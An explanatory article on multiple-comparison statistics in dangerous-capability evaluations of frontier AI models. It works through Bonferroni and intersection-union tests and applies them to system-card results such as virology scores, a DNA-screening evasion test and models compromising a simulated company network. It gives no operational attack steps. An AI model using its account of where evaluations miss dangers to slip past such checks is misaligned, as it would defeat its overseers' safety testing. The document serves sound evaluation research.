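# Multiple-comparison corrections and warning signs in dangerous-capability evaluations

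## False alarms and missed dangers when many tests are run

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that would cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, run a suite of dozens of these evaluations before a release. Some results are warning signs, which the developer has said will lead to more testing, stronger safeguards or a higher risk classification.

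Every score in a suite depends partly on luck, because the questions could have been slightly different and a model may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. A few scores will therefore look alarming by chance, and a developer should expect more of these false alarms as it runs more tests. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. Their standard remedy, decades old, is to require stronger evidence from each test. In tests for dangers, this reduces false alarms but also causes developers to miss more real dangers.

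### Three kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the model must pick out every correct statement from a list. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties in early 2025. Until about then, developers could cite below-expert scores as a reason to rule out risk. METR argues that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to rule it out.

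An agent task requires a model to act rather than just answer questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in, and had models whose cyber safeguards were turned off try to compromise it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs.

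An uplift trial measures how well people perform tasks with and without AI models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Such trials are slow and expensive (METR puts the cost of this one at $1.9 million), and their results can quickly become outdated. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments,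 that 2026 models do not make.

Evaluators may use many tests to assess a single danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight benchmarks in four formats to study how much language models help novices with biology tasks. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes evaluations across five stages of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release.

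### One test against a threshold

Suppose a developer runs a benchmark of 100 questions and wants a warning if the model's true score is above 50%. The true score is the share of questions the model would get right over an unlimited supply of similar ones. The developer can't observe the true score, and has to judge whether it is above 50% from the score on these 100 questions.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data might contradict. Here the null hypothesis is that the true score is 50% or less. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "one-sided" for hypotheses of this form, which state that a quantity is no greater than some amount.

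The p-value is the probability that a model would score at least as high as observed if its true score were exactly 50%. If the questions behave like independent coin flips, a model right at that threshold would get 55 or more correct almost one time in five, so 55 correct answers give a p-value of 0.18. The p-value is 0.067 for 58 correct answers and 0.044 for 59.

The developer rejects the null hypothesis and treats the result as a warning sign when the p-value is at or below the significance level, alpha (α). Greenland and colleagues stress that alpha is part of a study's design and has to be fixed before the data come in, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data. The conventional alpha is 0.05, which on this benchmark means a warning at 59 or more correct answers.

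Two mistakes are possible. A false alarm (a Type I error) is a warning when the true score is in fact 50% or less, and alpha caps its probability. A missed danger (a Type II error) is silence when the true score is in fact above 50%. Alpha puts no useful cap on that one. Its probability depends on how far above the threshold the model is and on how many questions there are. Power is the probability that the test does give a warning when the true score has some stated value above the threshold:

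| True score | Power (chance of a warning) | Chance of a missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 24% | 76% |
| 60% | 62% | 38% |
| 65% | 91% | 9% |

A test that most analysts would call ordinary will therefore miss a model that is five points over the threshold about three times in four.

Two common misreadings of these quantities matter for safety. One is to read a p-value of 0.044 as a 4.4% chance that the model is below the threshold. As Greenland and colleagues explain, the calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that it is. The other is to read a large p-value as showing that the model is below the threshold. A score of 55 triggers no warning, even though the best single estimate of the true score is then 55%, which is above the threshold. In the laboratory trial, the main comparison had a p-value of 0.759, which could be mistaken for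 evidence of safety. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a completion rate about a quarter of the control group's to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues say that low completion rates limited the trial's power.

The coin-flip assumption is also doubtful, because benchmark questions often come in clusters, such as several about the same passage or experiment, and a model that gets one right tends to get the others right too. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated clustered questions and found that the typical chance error in a score was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times what the simple formula gives, depending on the strength of the clustering. With errors that much larger, a test with a nominal alpha of 5% would give false alarms between 12% and 22% of the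 time for a model at the threshold. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix this, so the analyst has to get each p-value right first.

Some statisticians would rather not use cut-offs at all. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) set out the American Statistical Association's position that policy decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, though they acknowledge that practical matters often require a yes or a no. After a 2019 editorial in one of the association's journals recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant", a task force replied in the *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* that significance tests are important tools when applied and interpreted properly. The case for a cut-off is stronger for warning signs than in most science, because a developer with a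 product to release has a strong incentive to explain away an awkward result, and a cut-off that it set beforehand makes this harder.

### How false alarms add up

Now let the developer run m tests, each at level α, on a model that is exactly at the threshold in all of them. The chance that any one test stays quiet is 1 − α. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − α) multiplied by itself m times. The chance of at least one false alarm is whatever remains:

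1 − (1 − α)^m

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a group of tests. At α = 0.05, it is 14% for 3 tests, 46% for 12 and 92% for 50. A developer that runs 50 such tests should expect two or three false alarms.

The formula depends on two assumptions that don't hold for real suites. One is that the model's true score is exactly at every threshold. If its true score were 45% on twelve benchmarks like the one above, each would give a false alarm only about 1 time in 300, and the chance of any false alarm in the suite would be about 4%. The 46% is therefore a worst case for independent tests. It is roughly right for a model near many thresholds at once, but far too high for a model well below them.

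The other assumption is that the tests are independent. A model that does unexpectedly well on one virology test will probably do well on the next, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same suites, and fewer suites contain any. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models on the same 400 questions and compared them in pairs, which makes six tests. The formula gives a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The simulated rate was 19%, which is lower because the tests overlapped but still almost four times the nominal 5%. If each of twelve tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one ranges from 5%, if false alarms always occur on all twelve together, to 60%, if no two ever occur together. Analysts seldom know where in that range a given suite falls.

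### The Bonferroni rule

The Bonferroni correction works without this information. It tests each of the m comparisons at level α/m, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. With twelve evaluations and an overall rate of 5%, the level for each is about 0.0042, and the warning threshold on the 100-question benchmark rises from 59 to 64 correct answers.

The proof needs only the union bound, the fact that the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. (The sum counts any overlap more than once, so it can only be too big.) Suppose that k of the m null hypotheses are true, and let A₁, …, Aₖ be the events that the tests falsely reject them. Then:

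P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₖ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₖ)

≤ k × α/m ≤ α, since k is at most m.

Neither line assumes that the tests are independent, so the guarantee holds however they depend on one another. It also holds when some of the null hypotheses are false, meaning that the model really is dangerous in some respects and the question is only whether the other warnings are spurious. The significance levels can differ between tests, as long as they add up to no more than α. *Multiple Inference*, a University of Texas guide to common statistical mistakes, gives the example of a researcher who allots 0.04 to planned tests and reserves 0.01 for unexpected findings, provided that the researcher chooses this split before the analysis.

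In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the correction reduced the error rate from 19% to 4.2%. The same paper applied it to real scores from six open models on 1,497 shared questions. Of the 15 pairwise differences, 5 had p-values below 0.05, and 3 of those remained significant after the correction. The correction has little effect on very strong results. If the threshold for AISI's network had been a 50% success rate, 12 successes in 12 independent runs would have a p-value of 1 in 4,096, low enough to remain a warning sign after a correction for 200 comparisons. A middling result, such as a score of 61 out of 100, is a warning sign when tested alone but not as one of twelve tests. That score might be luck, or the model's true score might be 61%. A stepwise version, the Holm correction, gives the same guarantee and loses somewhat less power, but it still reduces false alarms at the risk of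 missing real dangers.

### What does m count?

The proof works for any m, so it doesn't help in choosing one. That choice is partly a matter of honesty. *Multiple Inference* tells analysts to count all the tests they have done, not only those they report, and Wasserstein and Lazar want researchers to disclose every hypothesis they explored. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model scores, follows this practice. Its example ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but it corrects for all 36 pairs. Under Bonferroni, correcting for 36 comparisons instead of eight lowers the significance level for each test from 0.006 to 0.0014.

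Even when every test is disclosed, analysts can count the number of comparisons, m, in different ways. In the laboratory trial, people with AI models did better at growing cells, and among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the p-value for that difference was 0.025, which is below 0.05. But the trial tested four individual tasks, and with m = 4 the p-value would have to be below 0.0125. The trial also analysed each task on two sets of participants, so one could argue for m = 8. A release suite raises the same question on a larger scale, because each evaluation may have its own subtasks and settings, and the suite covers largely unrelated dangers. If m counts everything, each hacking test that a developer adds makes a warning about biological weapons harder to trigger. Whether that is ever reasonable depends on which comparisons belong in one family, the group over which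 the analyst controls the error rate.

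## What frontier developers now count as a warning sign

How much a correction matters depends on where developers set their thresholds and what they do after a model crosses one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that names a few dangers and, for each, the levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The policies describe most of these levels in words, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, but most tests produce numbers. The companies use system cards and similar reports to explain how they got from the numbers to a level.

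### Precautionary ratings and early alerts

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the company doesn't wait for proof before acting on them. In its 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI treats the product as High in biology and chemistry and activates the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned similarly about cybersecurity in 2026. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. The system card (OpenAI, 2026) then described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach that level. AISI considers its Zero Energy result to support the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2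 Astra. The rating affects access, since under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, only a group of testers would at first get access for advanced cybersecurity work.

A company that takes precautions whenever it cannot rule out a dangerous capability has already decided to tolerate false alarms. A multiple-comparison correction would undermine that decision, because it reduces false alarms by making real warning signs easier to miss.

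Google DeepMind gets a similar margin of safety by placing an alert below the level it worries about. Google DeepMind (2024) defined Critical Capability Levels, the minimum capability a model would need to play a role in severe harm, and planned "early warning evaluations" to alert it when a model approached one. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that most response plans following an alert would combine security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) with deployment measures such as detecting and filtering misuse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical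 level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that follows companies' terms.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds Tracked Capability Levels, one of which covers stealth and situational awareness. According to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and mitigation when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

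A correction reduces the margin that an early alert provides. Suppose the 100-question benchmark from the earlier example, with its 50% threshold, serves as the alert for a capability that becomes critical at 65%. Without a correction, a model at the critical level would have a 9% chance of failing to set off the alert. Correcting for twelve tests would raise that chance to more than a third.

### Seven lines in one system card

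Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological danger, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. A CB-2 model can substitute for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one.

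For CB-1, Anthropic used two long virology tasks, in which the model has to plan a complex process from start to finish; the Virology Capabilities Test; and a test of whether the model can get around the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. For CB-2, it used two tests with unpublished data. In one, the model receives measurements for some RNA sequences, predicts the measurements for others and designs better sequences. Anthropic compares its scores with those of 57 human participants. In the other, the model predicts which modified shells of a harmless virus, of a type that gene therapies use, will assemble correctly. For every test Anthropic states what result it would consider "notable":

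| Danger | Test | Notable if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Long virology task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Long virology task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Virology questions | at least 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| Known weapons (CB-1) | DNA screening | success for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | RNA prediction | mean above the 75th percentile of humans | above the 90th percentile |
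| Novel weapons (CB-2) | RNA design | mean above the 75th percentile of humans | above it |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Virus shells | mean above a standard protein model | above it |

Mythos 5.1 crossed six of the seven lines but kept its predecessor's classification. Anthropic concluded that the model may have CB-1 capabilities, but it had already assumed this of earlier models, so the safeguards were in place: classifiers that block dangerous conversations, access controls, a bug bounty and security against theft of the weights. It also concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, despite crossing all three lines in that part of the table. Experts who tried to use the model for harm, known as red teaming, had found weaknesses that Anthropic considers disqualifying, such as a lack of novel ideas and overly optimistic plans. As a precaution, Anthropic kept the wider restrictions on biology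 research that it had introduced with Mythos 5.

All seven comparisons use a plain score or average and a threshold. Anthropic shows 95% confidence intervals for the virology questions and the DNA screening test, and plots the eight separate attempts at each CB-2 test. But it doesn't ask whether an interval lies wholly above the threshold. It also gives no p-values and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons for any of the seven. OpenAI did make such a correction in a 2024 biology study.

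The omission makes no difference to the virology questions. If the test had only 100 questions, the typical chance error in a score of 0.58 would be about 0.05, and the gap to the expert average is seven times that. The omission could matter for the first long task. If single attempts typically vary by 0.10 around the model's true average, an average of 0.81 would need about 270 attempts to be significantly above 0.80 at the 5% level, whereas an average of 0.87 would need about six. Correcting for the two tasks raises these numbers to about 380 and eight. So 0.87 is probably significantly above 0.80 with or without the correction, but 0.81 can't be distinguished from 0.80 unless Anthropic ran the task hundreds of times.

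Small differences in scores can also come from the way a developer runs a test. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and that seems right, but a gap of 0.01 on another test then deserves the same caution. Correcting for the number of tests would not address errors of this kind.

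For other dangers, the card has fewer numerical thresholds that would need correcting for multiple comparisons. Anthropic reports four evaluations of cyber capability. One of them, ExploitBench, breaks a software attack into 16 steps, tests 41 known flaws in a browser component five times each, and produces three summary measures. But Anthropic defines its two cyber tiers in words rather than scores, so no ExploitBench score alone would have moved Mythos 5.1 from Tier 1 to Tier 2. Tier 2 means complete, autonomous operations with novel offensive methods, and Anthropic kept the model in Tier 1 because it had not yet seen such methods.

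### "All" rules and "at least one" rules

The DNA screening test has two levels of concern. For low concern, a model must meet every grading criterion for all ten pathogens using at least one method. For high concern, it must do so using every method. These rules already combine the ten results into one, which changes what a multiple-comparison correction should do.

Suppose a developer tests each pathogen separately at level α and raises a warning only if all ten tests reject. If the model lacks the capability for even one pathogen, a false warning requires that pathogen's test to reject wrongly, which happens with probability at most α. This rule therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α without any correction, and dividing α by ten would only make dangers harder to detect.

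To reach even low concern on this test, a model must defeat the screening for all ten pathogens. A model that succeeds with each pathogen 90% of the time, independently, will succeed with all ten only 35% of the time (0.9^10). Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one, far below that threshold. But a model that succeeded with nine would not reach low concern either, which hardly seems reassuring. Anthropic says that the automatic grading may pass designs that would not work and fail some that might, and it plans to retire the test.

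An "at least one" rule, by contrast, raises the chance of a false alarm, because each additional route to a warning is another opportunity for one. The low-concern rule contains one, since success with any single method is enough. If there were three methods and ten pathogens, a Bonferroni correction would divide α by three, the number of methods, rather than by thirty, the number of method-pathogen pairs. An analyst who corrects without first reading the rule can easily get m wrong by a factor of ten. The policies' top-level thresholds also use "at least one" rules. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if OpenAI finds that either of two conditions holds. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up progress.

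### Snapshots and attempts

Developers test several snapshots, which are saved versions of a model from different points in training. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score any snapshot achieved on each automated biological and chemical test, to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities. Some of these snapshots were "helpful-only", meaning they lacked the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

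Taking the highest of several scores is equivalent to an "at least one" rule. If four equally capable snapshots have independent errors and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%. On a 100-question benchmark, the best of four such snapshots with true scores of 50% would score about 55% on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because real snapshots answer the same questions and share most of their training. Developers accept it deliberately because a refusal or a badly configured run can hide a capability, and the highest score is less likely to miss it. Correcting for the number of snapshots would partly cancel that protection.

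The CB-2 tests of Mythos 5.1 use a stricter rule, under which the average of eight attempts must cross the threshold. One attempt at RNA prediction beat the best of the 57 human participants, but Anthropic would have counted a second, higher threshold as crossed only if the average had also beaten that participant. Anthropic also added two measures for this task after finding that they separate recent models better, but kept the thresholds on the original measures. This is good practice, since a developer that can choose among four measures after seeing the scores can usually find one that gives the result it wants.

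An outside reader can't judge any of this without knowing how many tests, snapshots and attempts lie behind each score. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark evaluations in model reports. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it to compare three reports from spring 2025, all among the most detailed of that time, to see which parts of their methods developers report or omit. They value such reports partly because third parties can use them to review the evaluations. Inconsistent statements can easily make that review difficult, as in the Mythos 5.1 card. In its summary of findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the catastrophic-risk evaluations on the final snapshot. Two pages later it states that it ran the chemical and biological ones on several snapshots, and that several of the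 CB-1 scores come from an earlier, helpful-only version. A reader would get a different number of comparisons, m, from each statement.

### From thresholds to overall judgment

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", each with its own package of safeguards. For every model, the company had to decide whether a given level was required, and it described tests by whether they could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026 and explains the change in the Mythos Preview card, the first under the new version. It must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk, which draws on automated tests, uplift trials, red teaming, outside assessments and trends during training. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final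 determination.

The change was justified because Mythos Preview had scored so high on many of the most objective tests that they were no longer very informative, which left Anthropic with evidence it describes as noisy or subjective. On the virology questions, for example, two models that score 0.58 and 0.59 are both well above the 0.221 threshold, so the threshold can't distinguish them. A strict yes-or-no rule would have kept producing the same result for every new model.

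As a result, outsiders can no longer tell which result would have led to a different decision. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that this conclusion depends too heavily on the subjective ratings of possibly fewer than ten experts. Only three assessed chemistry. Two rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a zero. Statistical corrections can't do much to resolve such a large disagreement among three raters.

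The criteria are no clearer for newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again applies CB-1 but not CB-2, on the grounds that the model did not improve on several of the weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release on November 9. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes that release's system card on an exercise in which teams used the model to write scientific plans. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model doesn't reach CB-2 and asks how much higher the number would have to be for it to do so. If nobody can answer that, nobody can calculate how often the procedure gives false alarms or misses dangers, because both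 rates depend on which results trigger a warning.

The thresholds have also changed. In April, CB-2 meant significantly helping threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading many models already did this, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research. The September definition of CB-2 requires that a model substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critic calls this a strictly harder threshold and objects that Anthropic presented it as a clarification. Anthropic did announce its intention beforehand, but the new wording is more demanding, as the critic says. In statistical terms, Anthropic changed the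 null hypothesis, which can remove a warning far more easily than dividing α by twelve, and no multiple-comparison correction protects against it.

Numerical thresholds also require judgment. One of Anthropic's criteria for automated AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate, published days before the Mythos 5.2 release, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just below the threshold, and possibly as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's decision in the system card not to apply the threshold. One day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

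### What a correction can still change

When no single test decides the outcome, a correction can't control the error rate of the final decision, but it can help the decision-maker judge how much of the evidence might be luck. If each of the seven lines for Mythos 5.1 were a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would produce 0.35 crossings on average, and the model made six. Multiple comparisons therefore don't plausibly explain the pattern, even if the 0.81 was lucky. The disagreement is over whether the tests measure the ability to make weapons, which statistics alone can't settle.

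A correction matters more when a result still automatically triggers an action, such as further testing after an alert. There may soon be more such triggers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic adds protective measures before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and proposes intermediate levels between CB-1 and CB-2 that would track how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. These levels would make decisions about when to add protections easier to check, but they would also add comparisons, and developers would have to decide whether to correct for them.

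A correction can also limit how freely a developer discounts an inconvenient result. On a test that involves running a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appears to be saturated and uses simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but they applied before the model took the test, and Anthropic could have said then that no score would count. A developer could just as reasonably, and just as easily, object afterwards that the result was one alarming score out of dozens. If it wrote down its correction beforehand, it has already stated how much weight that objection should get.

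## State whether the test is meant to warn or to clear

An analyst has to write down the null hypothesis before choosing a correction, because it determines whether the correction makes the analysis more lenient or stricter. In a warning test, the null hypothesis is that the model is below the threshold, and rejecting it produces a warning. In a clearance test, the null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold, and rejecting it supports calling the model safe.

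Both tests can use the same scores. On the 100-question benchmark with a 50% threshold, where 59 or more correct answers raise a warning, the developer by symmetry clears the model at 41 or fewer. Scores in between do neither, and a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests widens that gap on both sides:

| Correction | Warning | Clearance | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 or more | 41 or fewer | 42 to 58 |
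| Bonferroni, twelve tests | 64 or more | 36 or fewer | 37 to 63 |

The correction removes the warning for a model that scores 61, which helps a developer that wants to release the model. But it also prevents a model that scores 39 from being cleared, which makes release harder. So a developer that reports only that it "applied a Bonferroni correction" hasn't told readers whether its analysis was cautious.

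Reversing the null hypothesis also changes which mistake alpha limits. In a clearance test, alpha caps the probability of a false clearance, which means clearing a model at or above the threshold, rather than the probability of a false alarm. There is no useful cap on the probability of failing to clear a model below the threshold. On the 100-question benchmark, a model with a true score of 35% has a 91% chance of clearance, but a model at 45%, which is also below the threshold, has only a 24% chance.

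### Who has to produce the evidence

Choosing a null hypothesis is partly a policy decision about who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a disagreement over who that should be. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to prove that models are dangerous, which calls for warning tests. Miotti and Wasil want developers to give "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors commonly do, which calls for clearance tests.

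The European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* takes the second approach. Under this guidance, analysts of a field study start by assuming that the pesticide harms bees, because simpler tests have not excluded a risk. One reason for reversing the usual null hypothesis of no effect is that people often interpret a non-significant result as a complete lack of effects. Anthropic reasoned similarly, though without a formal test, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

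Righetti also points out that a test can give good evidence in one direction and poor evidence in the other. A model that fails a test of biology knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes can't necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon. By this reasoning, question benchmarks are better suited to clearing models than to raising warnings. But few of them can still clear a frontier model, because the strongest models now outscore experts.

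A developer should choose the type of test based on the conclusion it intends to draw. It needs a warning test if it will respond to a high score by testing further, and a clearance test if it wants to state that the model lacks a capability.

### Why the absence of a warning is not evidence of safety

An ordinary p-value can only provide evidence against the null hypothesis, as Halsey (2025) reminds biologists in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, but researchers still often read a large one as support for it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* suggests they do this partly because they often need to show that an effect is absent or negligible, which the standard test can't do. Developers have the same need before every release.

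The mistake also rewards weak testing. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises large projects that counted a replication as successful when both the original study and the repeat found nothing significant. It notes that researchers can almost always achieve this kind of success if their samples are small enough.

On a ten-question benchmark with a threshold of 50% and an alpha of 5%, a warning requires at least nine correct answers. A model with a true score of 70% would fall short of nine about 85% of the time, so a developer that treated the lack of a warning as evidence of safety would usually declare this model safe. In a clearance test on the same questions, the model would have to get at most one right. Even a safe model with a true score of 35% would do that only 9% of the time, so the developer would have a reason to write more questions.

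For rare failures, the simplest clearance test is a run of prompts without a single harmful answer. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model gives harmful answers to at least 1% of prompts. The chance of no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts is then at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so a clean run of that length rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the 299-prompt figure and shows how quickly such evidence weakens for rarer harms. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to them, and the developer would need 2,995 clean prompts to reject that rate at the 5% level. Kaur finds that a clean run on AdvBench reduces the odds of a 0.1% harm rate, relative to a 0.05% rate, by less than a quarter.

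### "Any" and "all"

Whether several tests need a correction depends on how the developer combines them. If any one of twelve warning tests is enough for a warning, the developer has to correct if it wants to limit false alarms. (It may not want to. European medicines regulators consider such adjustments counterproductive when the tests only flag possible safety risks.)

Now suppose the developer clears a model only if all twelve clearance tests reject. Adding a test can only make a false clearance less likely, because that test must reject too. The developer can therefore run every test at the full 5% significance level.

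Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for products that have to meet several standards. His example is upholstery fabric, for which an American specification set nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer wants to limit the risk of accepting a fabric that fails any of them. Berger tests each property separately at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

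The proof takes one line. For a suite of m clearance tests, the combined null hypothesis is that the model is at or above the threshold in at least one respect. Suppose that this is true, and call one such respect j. Then:

P(all m tests reject) ≤ P(test j rejects) ≤ α

The first inequality holds because all the tests can reject only if test j does. The second is the definition of a test at level α. The proof works for any number of tests, whether or not they are independent. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because the null hypothesis is a union ("dangerous in this respect or that one") and the model passes only in the intersection, where every test rejects.

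Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the worst-case false-clearance rate is exactly α, so loosening the individual tests would push it above α. The worst case is a model that is right at one threshold and far below the other eleven. Those eleven tests almost certainly reject, so the decision depends on the twelfth, which wrongly rejects 5% of the time. If the model is right at two thresholds and those two tests are independent, the chance of a false clearance is at most 0.25%.

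Medicines regulators apply the same rule. *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (EMEA, now the European Medicines Agency, 2002) states that no formal adjustment is necessary when a trial must show a significant effect on every primary measure, because the company has no "opportunity to select the most favourable result". It gives trials in Alzheimer's disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as examples. It treats medicines that combine two substances the same way, because the combination must beat each substance on its own.

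The same reasoning applies to warnings, which gives four cases:

| Rule | Mistake to limit | Correction needed to limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn if any test rejects "below" | False alarm | Yes |
| Warn only if all tests reject "below" | False alarm | No |
| Clear only if all tests reject "at or above" | False clearance | No |
| Clear if any test rejects "at or above" | False clearance | Yes |

If making a weapon takes five steps and a model can't help with one of them, a developer may reasonably argue that the model can't help make the weapon, so clearing it on any one step is enough. But if the model is exactly at the threshold on all five steps and the tests are independent, running each test at the 5% level gives a 23% chance that at least one wrongly clears it. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer should test each step at the 1% level, even if it reports only the step that the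 model failed.

An "all" rule also has to be fixed in advance. Suppose a developer may drop one of the twelve tests after seeing the scores, perhaps because the test now looks flawed. A model that is dangerous in exactly one respect will then usually pass, because the developer will drop the one test it failed.

### The price of an "all" rule

Safe models also have to pass every test. If each of twelve independent tests has 90% power, meaning that it clears a safe model nine times in ten, the chance that a safe model passes all of them is 0.9^12, or 28%. That chance is higher if the tests tend to fail together, up to 90%. EMEA also warns companies that, in the worst case, the chance of wrongly failing is the sum of the separate chances, and that they have to plan the size of the trial accordingly.

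A Bonferroni correction would make a model even less likely to pass all twelve clearance tests, without protecting against anything. On the 100-question benchmark, a model with a true score of 35% has a 91% chance of passing one uncorrected test and a 32% chance of passing all twelve. Dividing alpha by twelve would reduce the chance of passing all twelve to below 1%.

Combining the scores differently won't help much either. Berger used a theorem by Lehmann to show that, under stricter conditions, this method has the most power of any test at the same level in which a better result never turns a pass into a fail. Averaging the twelve scores would clear more safe models, but it would also clear a model that scores 30% on eleven benchmarks and 60% on the twelfth, because its average is 32.5%.

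The remedy is to use more questions in each test. To give a safe model a 90% chance of passing all twelve, each test needs about 99% power. If the model's true score is 35% and the threshold is 50%, that takes about 175 questions per test instead of 100.

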